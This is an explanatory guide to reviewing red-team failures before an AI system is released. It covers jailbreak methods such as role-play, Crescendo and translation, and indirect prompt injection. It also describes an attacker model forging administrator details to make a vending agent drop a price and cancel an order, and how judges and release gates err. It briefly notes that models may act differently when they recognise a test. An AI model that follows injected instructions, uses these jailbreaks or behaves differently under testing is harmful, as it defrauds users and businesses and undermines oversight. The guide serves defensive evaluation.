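# Human review of red-team failures before an AI system is released

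## What a red-team failure is and how it reaches a reviewer

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful or unauthorised behaviour before others do. AI developers adopted it from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker. They do much of it before releasing a system, while they can still change it, and they increasingly use other AI systems to carry out the attacks. An automated campaign can report hundreds of failures that no person has looked at. In a human review, people examine those failures and work out whether and how each one should affect the release.

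Red teams target the data, infrastructure and applications around a product's language model as well as the model itself, according to *What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A failure may therefore lie in a payment tool or an email reader while the model itself behaves much as its developer intended.

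### What the attacks try to do

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits or detects harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filters, limits on what the system has permission to do, and monitoring that detects abuse after it happens. Much of red teaming is a search for ways past these measures.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *AI jailbreak*, Kumari describes users who ask a model to play a character with no rules, or who disguise a request with odd spellings or a translation. Crescendo, a technique named by Microsoft, uses a series of harmless questions to move a conversation gradually towards restricted content. Microsoft said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the safeguard was meant to prevent. Anthropic, which makes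 the Claude models, notes that some jailbreaks lead only to minor misbehaviour, while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, such as an email, and the AI follows them. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives "forward this file" and "send this payment" as typical hidden instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and also describes a direct form, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions to the model.

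### People and software as attackers

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release. It eventually recruited 41, in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and healthcare. Microsoft wanted to use GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft first had more than 20 of its own specialists probe the model itself, with no fixed list of risks. Later, more than 50 attacked Bing Chat, the product built on the model, with Microsoft's safeguards in place. They worked from a list of known risks and still found new ones.

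Some red teaming is open to the public. Gray Swan's contest offers $300,000 in prize money to people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Human testers also find failures that don't come from attacks. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming*, an account of testing at the business-software company, includes mistakes by ordinary users, such as typing "Acme Kinc" instead of "Acme Inc.", which may produce a bad answer. Human testers bring context and unusual ideas, but they are slow. Software can run tens of thousands of attacks and repeat them after each change to the system, so developers can see whether a fix held. Salesforce combines human and automated testing by generating random variations on attacks that have already worked for human testers.

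In automated red teaming, software writes the attacks and scores the answers. Often one AI model now attacks another, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red to do this. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in far more cases than the human contestants had. OpenAI also tested it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office and talks to customers over the messaging service Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with forged details that marked it as coming from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red also got the agent to cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-Red is better than people overall, since people may find classes of attack that it would miss.

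### From an attack to a flag

An automated campaign has an attacker that writes the prompts, a target that answers them, and a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a model, a classifier or a rule. In an early campaign at Google DeepMind, one language model wrote about 500,000 opening questions, a chatbot based on the company's Gopher model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the questions that had led to harmful answers.

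Newer attackers revise as they go. GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and sends it to the target. It gets back a record of what the target did and feedback from judge models. It then edits the draft and tries again before submitting a final version, which is the only one that counts.

Before an attack is scored, software checks that it followed the rules. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response (for example, the text returned when the target searches the web or opens an email) or a few unprivileged files. A real attacker could plausibly do this, but could not rewrite the search tool itself. In the jailbreak exercises, the software also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing materially new.

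Then the judge scores the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a public competition, used a language model as the judge. The model received a description of the scenario, a list of criteria and the transcript, with the attacker's hidden text removed. It judged only the target's last turn, including any actions the target took, and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. An attack had to meet every criterion to count as a success. Judges need not be especially capable models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge, and also tried having the target judge attacks against itself.

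When the judge scores an attempt as a success, the campaign software logs it as a flag, which no person has checked yet. A flag becomes a confirmed failure once reviewers have reproduced it and verified that the judge scored it correctly. Some flags are never confirmed. For example, when OpenAI reran the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest against its GPT-5.6 model, human inspection showed that the only recorded success was a grading error.

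Many flags may also reflect only a few distinct faults. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which two attack tools targeted the same small model on 560 practice tasks, and one produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers found that such tools tend to find a trick that works, such as telling the target that the user's task is already finished, and then reuse it in new words. One tool had a built-in check for variety, which it satisfied by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

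Campaigns usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge scores as successful. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by human red-teamers, or 2.8% per attempt. Wallace and colleagues instead count the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds, which gives a higher figure for the same system whenever the attacker has several tries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports prompt-injection results as success within 15 attacks, with models ranging from 2.3% to 94.3%. A rate is almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries. On all of these measures, a rude poem counts as much as a stolen payment, provided each met its own test's definition of success.

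### An invented example

Take an invented online grocer whose AI assistant answers product questions and can issue refunds of up to $50. Before release, the grocer runs a campaign of 2,000 automated attempts against the assistant. The judge flags 313 of them, an attack success rate of 15.65%. That figure does not tell the invented grocer whether it has a serious problem, a trivial one or several of each. Three failures from its testing are very different from one another:

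- Failure A is an insulting rhyme about the grocer, which the assistant writes after a long role-play. When testers repeat the attack 50 times, it works once.
- Failure B is a refund. Hidden text in a forwarded email makes the assistant pay it without the required check. This works in 3 of 50 repeats.
- Failure C is a wrong answer about allergens. A human tester asked an ordinary question that mixed two languages, and the assistant got it wrong once.

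In this invented case, a jailbreak produced the rhyme and a prompt injection produced the refund. The allergen answer came from neither, since nobody was attacking the assistant. The automated loop was therefore not involved, and this failure reaches a reviewer only because the tester reported it.

### Rare failures and harmful failures

A reviewer who labels the invented grocer's three failures edge cases still has to decide whether any of them is critical. An edge case is a failure that needs conditions rarely met in use. A critical vulnerability is one that could cause severe harm and that someone could realistically trigger in the released product. A failure can be both, because how rarely it happens doesn't determine how much damage it does. Salesforce gives the example of a passenger in an autonomous car who moves into the driver's seat while the car is in motion. Few passengers will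 ever do this, but a car that handles it badly could kill someone.

A failure's rarity also matters less when someone is trying to cause it. In the invented example, an email with hidden refund instructions will almost never turn up by accident, but a fraudster can write one on purpose and, if it works 3 times in 50, keep sending it. No attacker has a reason to seek out the allergen failure, but any customer who shops in two languages could run into it, and the wrong answer is dangerous for a customer with a severe allergy. The rhyme takes a long, deliberate conversation to produce and mostly embarrasses the grocer.

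The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A reviewer has to estimate each separately before combining them. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also separates them, with two scores for severity and two for likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

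### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A confirmed failure matters most at a release gate, a point in development that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions. The large developers have published conditions of roughly this type. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds at which the developer applies extra scrutiny, safeguards or both. A developer may still release a model after a worrying test result. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

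Reviewers can mistakenly hold back a system over a harmless failure or release one with a dangerous failure. The invented grocer would make the first mistake if it delayed its assistant for weeks over the rhyme, while customers waited and engineers worked on a harmless problem. It would make the second if it looked at 3 successes in 50, called the refund failure an edge case and released the assistant.

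Reviewers who see alarming outputs lean towards holding back the release. The Frontier Model Forum, describing Anthropic's tests for national-security risks, points out that one worrying answer is not enough to cause real-world harm, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help across many tasks. That reasoning does not apply to every system, since a single wrong answer about allergens from the invented grocer's assistant could cause harm.

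A stricter rule prevents more dangerous releases but causes more needless delays. Anthropic describes the same trade-off for the filters that screen individual cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. It set them to block a wider range of doubtful requests than on earlier models, accepting that they would turn away more legitimate users so that it could be more confident of catching harmful requests. Reviewers at a release gate can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only by learning more about the failure.

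Reviewers follow a set order, first confirming that the failure is real, since there is no point in rating the harm of a grading error. They then rate how much harm the failure could do, estimate how likely it is in use, and check whether the deployed product would stop it. Finally, they decide what to do about it and record the decision and the reasons.

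## Why a failed test should not block a release automatically

A developer could skip human review and use software to block releases automatically. Software teams often run automatic tests on every new version of a product and block any version that fails. *Red Team Automation*, a chapter of an online handbook for red teamers, shows how to do the same with an AI product. Its sample script attacks each new version and blocks it if more than 5% of the attacks succeed. For known high-risk jailbreaks, the chapter recommends a limit of zero.

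AI developers have published numerical limits as well. xAI, which makes the Grok models, said in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK is a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

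Rules like these are quick to apply and easy to check. There are three main arguments against using them to decide whether to release a system, and a developer can answer some of these arguments by writing a better rule.

### With enough attempts, almost any system fails

Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attack does not affect the next. A single attack then comes to nothing with probability 1 − p, and n attacks in a row all come to nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

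1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack on a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attacks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In 100 attacks, it is only about 9.5%. If the developer allows no failures at all, the system will probably be released after 100 attacks but almost certainly blocked after 5,000, even though it is equally safe in both cases.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also give the formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, but warn that it may not describe attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. Differences in difficulty matter most when an attacker keeps retrying the same request, since some requests get through quickly and others hardly ever do. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak experiments in which the success rate, averaged over many prompts, approached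 100% much more slowly than a single fixed p would predict. Uneven difficulty does not make the zero-failure rule easier to pass, though. If 5,000 independent attacks have an average success probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3% or higher, however much the attacks differ in difficulty.

Repetition is a bigger problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for many attempts describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ. One of its own tests sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, which amounted to little more than one attempt. Automated attackers often reword the same trick, so the 5,000 attacks might be 50 tricks repeated 100 times each, and the chance of at least one success would then be only about 5%. The 99.3% therefore applies to a varied campaign, which is the kind a developer should want.

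Repeated attempts can also expose a weakness that a single attempt misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model, without any jailbreak. With one try per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, a judge based on the Qwen3 model counted at least one success for half of them.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will almost certainly flag at least one answer in 5,000, even if the system never fails. *Agentic Security* (2026) found that most of the jailbreaks its software reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

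### One success rate covers very different harms

A developer can avoid the zero-failure problem by allowing a small percentage of attacks to succeed, but a percentage doesn't account for how harmful each failure is. Suppose two systems are each attacked 5,000 times. The first fails 5 times (0.1%), and one of those failures is a working recipe for a nerve agent. The second fails 250 times (5%), and every failure is a rude poem. With a limit of 1%, the developer would release the first system and block the second.

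Success rates in real tests also vary by topic and attack method. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Across two attack methods, 5.76% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. For requests concerning child safety, the rate was 10.78%, and 18.6% with the stronger method. Claude Fable 5.1 had an overall rate of 8.19%, but attacks that used persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would have missed both weak points.

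Separate limits for separate harms would improve on a single overall rate, and *Red Team Automation* recommends a stricter limit for critical jailbreaks. Someone still has to decide which category a failure belongs in, and failures within a category differ, since one answer about explosives may be vague and another usable. This argument is therefore strong against a single overall rate but weaker against a detailed set of limits.

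The invented grocer's rate of 15.65% would exceed a 5% limit even if every flag counted in it were as harmless as the rhyme. The rate also leaves out the wrong allergen answer, which might be the most dangerous failure.

### A team can change the test and leave the system as it was

When a release depends on a number, the people who want the release have a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. They could run fewer attacks, use a weaker attacker, leave out a difficult category or choose a different judge.

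The choice of judge alone can decide whether a system passes a test. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%. The Qwen3 judge, which also considered how specific and convincing the answers were, gave it 2.7%. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English. A developer with a 5% limit would block the system under the first judge and release it under the second.

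The number of tries also matters. On the model Vicuna, one attack led another by 32 percentage points. After the researchers changed how many answers each attack could draw on and how one of them searched, the attack that had led trailed by 50 points.

A rule may also fail because it was written carelessly. The sample script in *Red Team Automation* prints a warning if no tests have run, but still approves the version. A critic noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI did not specify whether its 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions applied with or without jailbreaks.

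These examples show that a team could change its score without making the system safer, but not that any developer has done so deliberately. The incentive also affects human reviewers, who may work for the same manager and face the same deadline. A sensible response is to give control of the tests to people who are not responsible for meeting the release date, whether software or a reviewer makes the final decision.

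### The case for a fixed rule

The best reason to block automatically is that people are easy to persuade when a launch is close. The company may have promised customers a date, or a competitor may have just released something similar. Taken alone, each failure has a plausible excuse, such as that it is rare, that the attack was artificial, or that engineers can fix it next month. A reviewer who accepts one excuse will find it harder to refuse the next. Setting the limit before anyone knows which product it will delay leaves much less room for such arguments.

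A fixed rule also applies equally to a senior manager's favourite project and to a minor one. Two reviewers may disagree about the same failure, while software that applies a limit to the same score always reaches the same result. Outsiders can check whether a company kept to a number much more easily than whether it exercised good judgment. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggests this approach, in which developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to protective measures at each one, and prepare to pause if those measures are missing.

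Still, companies can change or drop their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Safety experts were divided over the update. xAI kept its two numerical limits in the December 2025 version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and dropped them from the June 2026 version. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

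None of this shows that judgment would have held up better, and it points to one clear advantage of written rules. Once they are published, anyone can compare two versions and see what a company removed, whereas outsiders have no such record if a reviewer quietly lowers the standard in a meeting.

### Hold the release until someone decides

A developer can keep much of the protection of a fixed rule by pausing the release automatically and having a person decide whether it goes ahead. When the judge flags an attack, the software puts the release on hold. Only a named person can lift the hold, by recording a decision after someone has reviewed the flag. Nobody has to argue for stopping the release, and anyone who wants to go ahead must get a specific person to take responsibility.

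If a hold on the release expires after a few days, a busy team can release the system without anyone deciding whether it should. If every flag needs a separate meeting, a long campaign will stall the release, and tired reviewers may start approving whatever they see. Grouping flags that share a cause reduces this burden. The invented grocer would hold its assistant while someone sorted the 313 flags, which should take far less time than weeks of engineering work on the rhyme.

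*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate with a similar middle option. The gate checked versions of an internal marketing assistant on five measures, including whether at least 95% of safety tests passed. It promoted a version that met all five limits, rejected one if any measure fell below 70% of its limit, and held anything in between for engineers to examine. Over 38 runs, it promoted 36 versions and rejected 2, both because too few answers cited sources. It never put a version on hold, and removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision. The study shows that a team can build such a gate and run it with few resources, but it is weak evidence about safety because it has one author, covers one system, and never tested the hold.

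The largest developers mostly treat a test result as a reason to look further or add safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that capability thresholds were a common feature. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, reaching a score set in advance indicates that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as expert red teaming and the quality of the tests, before deciding whether it has. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. xAI's 2026 framework similarly requires testing before release and ends with an overall judgment.

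OpenAI followed this approach with its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company concluded that Astra was the first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, and required stronger safeguards for the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

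These are the companies' own accounts, and phrases such as "overall judgment" make it easy to reach a convenient answer. A hold therefore needs a named decision as well as a review.

### Where an automatic block works

Some failures leave a reviewer with almost nothing to decide, such as the return of a critical failure that engineers had already fixed. *Red Team Automation* recommends keeping a library of every attack that has worked and rerunning those attacks on each new version. It gives the example of a role-play jailbreak that a provider had blocked and then accidentally allowed again in an update meant to improve coding. Reviewers have already judged such a failure once, so the developer can block the new version without asking them again.

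Even this kind of test needs enough runs. The handbook suggests repeating an attack 20 times and requiring the model to refuse in more than 95% of the runs, which means all 20. Suppose the invented grocer fixes its refund failure and a later update brings it back at the old rate of 3 in 50, or 6%. By the formula above, 20 runs would catch it only about 71% of the time, and 50 runs about 95%.

A leaked secret is also a good candidate for an automatic block, provided software can verify the leak. The developer can plant a made-up password in the material that the system must keep private and search every answer for that exact text. If the password appears, the system has leaked it, and the developer doesn't need a judge model to interpret the answer. OpenAI applies the same logic to training, which it now runs without internet access. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that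 the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Finally, a developer can declare some outputs unacceptable in advance, such as sexual material involving children. The judge may still be wrong about whether an output falls in such a category, so a person should be able to lift the block by showing that the flag was a mistake, but not by arguing that the harm is tolerable, because the developer has already decided that it is not.

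Emergencies need an exception, because a slow test could delay the repair of a released product that attackers are already exploiting. *Red Team Automation* lets an urgent fix skip the lengthy scans if a vice-president approves, but warns that skipping them may introduce new faults.

### When the tests find nothing

An automated run can find no failures in an unsafe system. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs in 1 attack in 10,000. The chance that 5,000 independent attacks all miss it is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If people then make 100,000 similar attempts on the released product, about 10 will succeed.

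More attempts help only with the kinds of attack the software tries. Testing with old jailbreaks can't reveal a new one, and the invented grocer could have run its attack campaign for months without asking the ordinary two-language question that produced the wrong allergen answer. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as xAI acknowledges. OpenAI treats a model's performance in a one-time test as a lower bound on its abilities, since better tools and prompting may bring out more after release.

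A release gate that requires human review only after a flag would let all of these cases through. Someone should therefore also sign off on clean runs, after checking whether the tests ran, how varied the attacks were and which harms they covered.

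## Checking that a flagged failure is real

A flag can put a release on hold before anyone knows whether the failure happened, so reviewers must first check whether it did. Judges make several kinds of mistake, and in a campaign where few attacks succeed, most flags may be false.

### How judges go wrong

Some judges give an answer too much credit for how it begins. A model may open with "Sure, here is" and then write something vague or harmless. According to *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Claude models, a single automated judge often counts such an answer as a successful attack.

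A reviewer who reads only the opening of an answer can also dismiss a real failure as a false alarm. Franco read a random sample of answers from Fable 5.1 that every judge in the study had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of those then supplied what the attacker wanted.

Other judges react to individual words. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI Moderation, a filter that scores an answer without seeing the request. For one model, it flagged 34 answers that a human reader had not counted as harmful. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

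Jokes can also trigger false flags. When asked for fake news, one model in the same study wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two filters flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would flag any joke that doesn't contain one.

Many judges give a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as a success. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model, so a company that downloads a popular judge may be using a cutoff that nobody there chose.

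### Did the system comply, and could the answer cause harm?

A judge's single verdict often mixes the question of whether the system did what the attacker asked, which Wan and colleagues call instruction compliance, with the question of whether the output could cause harm. The refusal-phrase judge checks only for signs of compliance, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checks whether the text itself is unsafe. A verdict can be correct by the judge's own standard and still mislead a reviewer who mistakes a test of compliance for a test of harm, or the reverse.

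Judgments of compliance and harm can differ. In the invented grocer's testing, the rhyme was compliant but nearly harmless, and the wrong allergen answer was dangerous even though nobody had asked for it. The invented refund failure was both compliant and harmful.

When Wan and colleagues labelled answers by hand, their criteria for a successful attack depended on the topic. For weapons and hacking, they counted any answer that set out steps, even steps that would not work. For fake news, they also required that the story could plausibly do harm, so they did not count a story about pirates. Another team could reasonably choose different criteria, but reviewers need to choose them before they start reading, or their judgments will vary with their mood.

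Reviewers should record separately whether the model complied and whether its output could cause harm. A model may comply but produce something useless, or refuse but include the harmful instructions in its refusal. Both are useful findings that a single yes or no would hide. At this stage, a reviewer only needs to decide whether harm is plausible. Once the failure is confirmed as real, reviewers can assess how severe the harm would be and how much capability the answer would add for an attacker who already has other tools.

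The reviewer must also know the subject well enough to tell whether a flagged failure is real. Wan and colleagues noticed that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject should pass the answer to someone who does.

### Eight judges, the same answers

Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by changing only the judge. They took 1,040 answers that two small, older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, had given under the same attack. One of the researchers labelled them all by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 4.2% of the Llama-2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama-3 answers. Eight judges common in published research then scored the same answers. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the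 model.

The table compares the flags from four of the judges with the 48 successes that the human reader found, and it shows how differently those judges erred. The totals and percentages are calculated from the errors that Wan and colleagues report.

| Judge | Flags | Flags the human reader agreed with | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 (60%) | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 (69%) | 3 |
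| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 (82%) | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 (22%) | 35 |

The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a widely used set of jailbreak tests, raised few false alarms but missed almost half of the successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 missed very few but raised more than three times as many false alarms as HarmBench. OpenAI Moderation did badly on both measures, partly because it has no category for misinformation, so it missed many of the fake news stories.

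Raw agreement would conceal most of this. When successes are rare, two raters who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree, even if they never pick out the same success. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation matched the human reader on 960 of the 1,040 answers, or 92.3%, but a rater who flagged 58 answers at random would match a reader who counted 48 successes about 90.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about .21.

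That was the lowest of the eight. The highest, .81, came from OpenAI's GPT-4o when its instructions specified what counted as harm and required a yes-or-no answer.

The human labels are also limited, because they came from a single annotator, the study's first author, who followed a guideline written after a trial run. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference point and accept that other people might label some answers differently. The study is good evidence that judges disagree about identical text, but it can't establish how often any of them would be wrong about a current product.

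Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found a similar split on 596 answers labelled by human majority vote. A dedicated classifier had a precision of .835, meaning about one in six of its flags was wrong, and a recall of .974, meaning it flagged 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks. Three general-purpose language models used as judges had precision between .81 and .94 but recall between .06 and .65.

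A judge that scores well in a published test may not score well on another system. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on answers that attacks had distorted and on answers from models other than those used to validate the judges, and found that their performance fell close to chance. A developer therefore has to check its judge against human labels from its own campaign.

### A panel of five machines

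One way to check a flagged failure is to ask several judges. Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests and used up to four attack methods on each Claude model. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed every flagged answer, and at least four had to agree.

The share of flags that survived this second reading was 15.5% for one attack method against Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for another against Fable 5.1. Two other methods against Opus 4.8 had survival rates of about 55%, so the rate can differ severalfold between attack methods even when the target is the same. The model that raised the flags may matter too, because Franco used a different one for the campaign with the 93.8% figure. A reviewer therefore can't use one campaign's survival rate to discount the flags from another.

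The panel confirmed as harmful 1,315 answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals can't be used to rank the models, because Fable 5.1 was tested with only two of the four attack methods and one campaign against Fable 5 stopped partway.

Every member of this panel was a machine. Franco calls the surviving answers "confirmed", but people read only small samples of them, and nobody has audited the main results at scale. A release review uses "confirmed" more strictly, so these answers are still flags, although much better ones than a single judge would produce.

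The five judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%. The result therefore depends on how many votes are needed to count an answer as harmful. Across the two attack methods that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 looked the least safe when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 looked the least safe when three or more were needed. When Franco required all five votes, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 5.76% to 1.37%.

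Drawing the judges from different companies guards against a known bias, in which a model is too lenient toward models from its own company. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) used one of Google's Gemini models to judge answers from three companies' models, then had GPT-4o rescore a sample. The two judges rated the same share of Claude's answers safe, but for Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26.0% safe and GPT-4o rated 18.0% safe. The sample was small, at 150 answers in all, but the result is a good reason not to let a model judge other models from the same company.

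A panel can't correct every error. Five language models may all count a fluent answer as a success even though it would be useless in practice. Franco's panel also received only flagged answers, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the first model had missed.

### Why most flags can be false

A fairly accurate judge can still produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students in cybersecurity label 279 conversations and compared the verdicts of three judge models with those labels. They estimated that the best judge flagged about 12% of the conversations without a violation and missed about 15% of those with one.

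Suppose the invented grocer's judge has the same error rates, and that 100 of the 2,000 attempts truly succeeded. The judge flags 85 of those 100, but it also flags 228 (12%) of the 1,900 attempts that failed.

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 228 | 313 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 1,672 | 1,687 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the invented grocer's 313 flags (27%) mark real failures. The judge wrongly flags a small share of the failed attacks, but failed attacks outnumber successful ones 19 to 1, so most of its flags are false alarms. It also misses 15 successful attacks.

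In general, if a share π of attempts succeed, and the judge has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the share of flags that are real is:

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

With the same judge and a true success rate of 50%, 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts would succeed. The judge would correctly flag 850 of them and wrongly flag 120 of the other 1,000, so 88% of its flags would be real. The judge's flags are therefore less trustworthy for a system that resists most attacks than for a weak one.

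Said and Sani's results fit this pattern. When experts labelled 270 answers, 94.4% of the Gemini judge's "unsafe" verdicts proved right. This share was high because about 72% of the answers were unsafe, not because the judge was unusually accurate. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones, close to the error rates in Rahman and colleagues' study.

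A developer that knows its judge's error rates can work backwards from the share of attempts flagged, r, to an estimate of the true success rate:

π = (r − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the invented grocer, this gives (0.1565 − 0.12) / 0.73, or 5%, which is the 100 successes assumed above. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 15% instead of 12%, the same 313 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.9%, or about 19 successes. An error rate estimated from a few hundred labelled answers could easily be off by that much. The correction is a useful warning about the total, but it doesn't show which flags are real, so people still have to read them.

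### Comparing one success rate with another

Judge errors also distort comparisons. If the invented grocer repaired half of the underlying failures, true successes would fall from 100 to 50, but with the same error rates, flags would fall only from 313 to about 277. A manager who saw this 12% drop might conclude that the repair had barely worked.

The choice of automated judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, although that gap could have been chance. OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%.

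*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of some underlying probability and sets two conditions that together justify comparing one rate with another. One condition, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. The paper's analogy is a medical study that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid. In red teaming, the equivalent mistake is to compare systems that faced different goals, different attack conditions or a different number of tries.

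Their other condition is measurement validity, meaning the test must measure what the team set out to measure. They distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's decision on whether an answer breaks company policy. A team wants to know how often the system fails by the expert's standard, but usually has only the judge's verdicts. The criterion itself can also be bad. For example, a judge could detect the word "hibiscus" perfectly and still be useless as a test of safety.

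A developer comparing two versions of a product should test both with the same attacks, number of tries, judge and cutoff. It should then check samples from both by hand, since the judge may make more mistakes on one version's answers than on the other's.

### Judges that check an action

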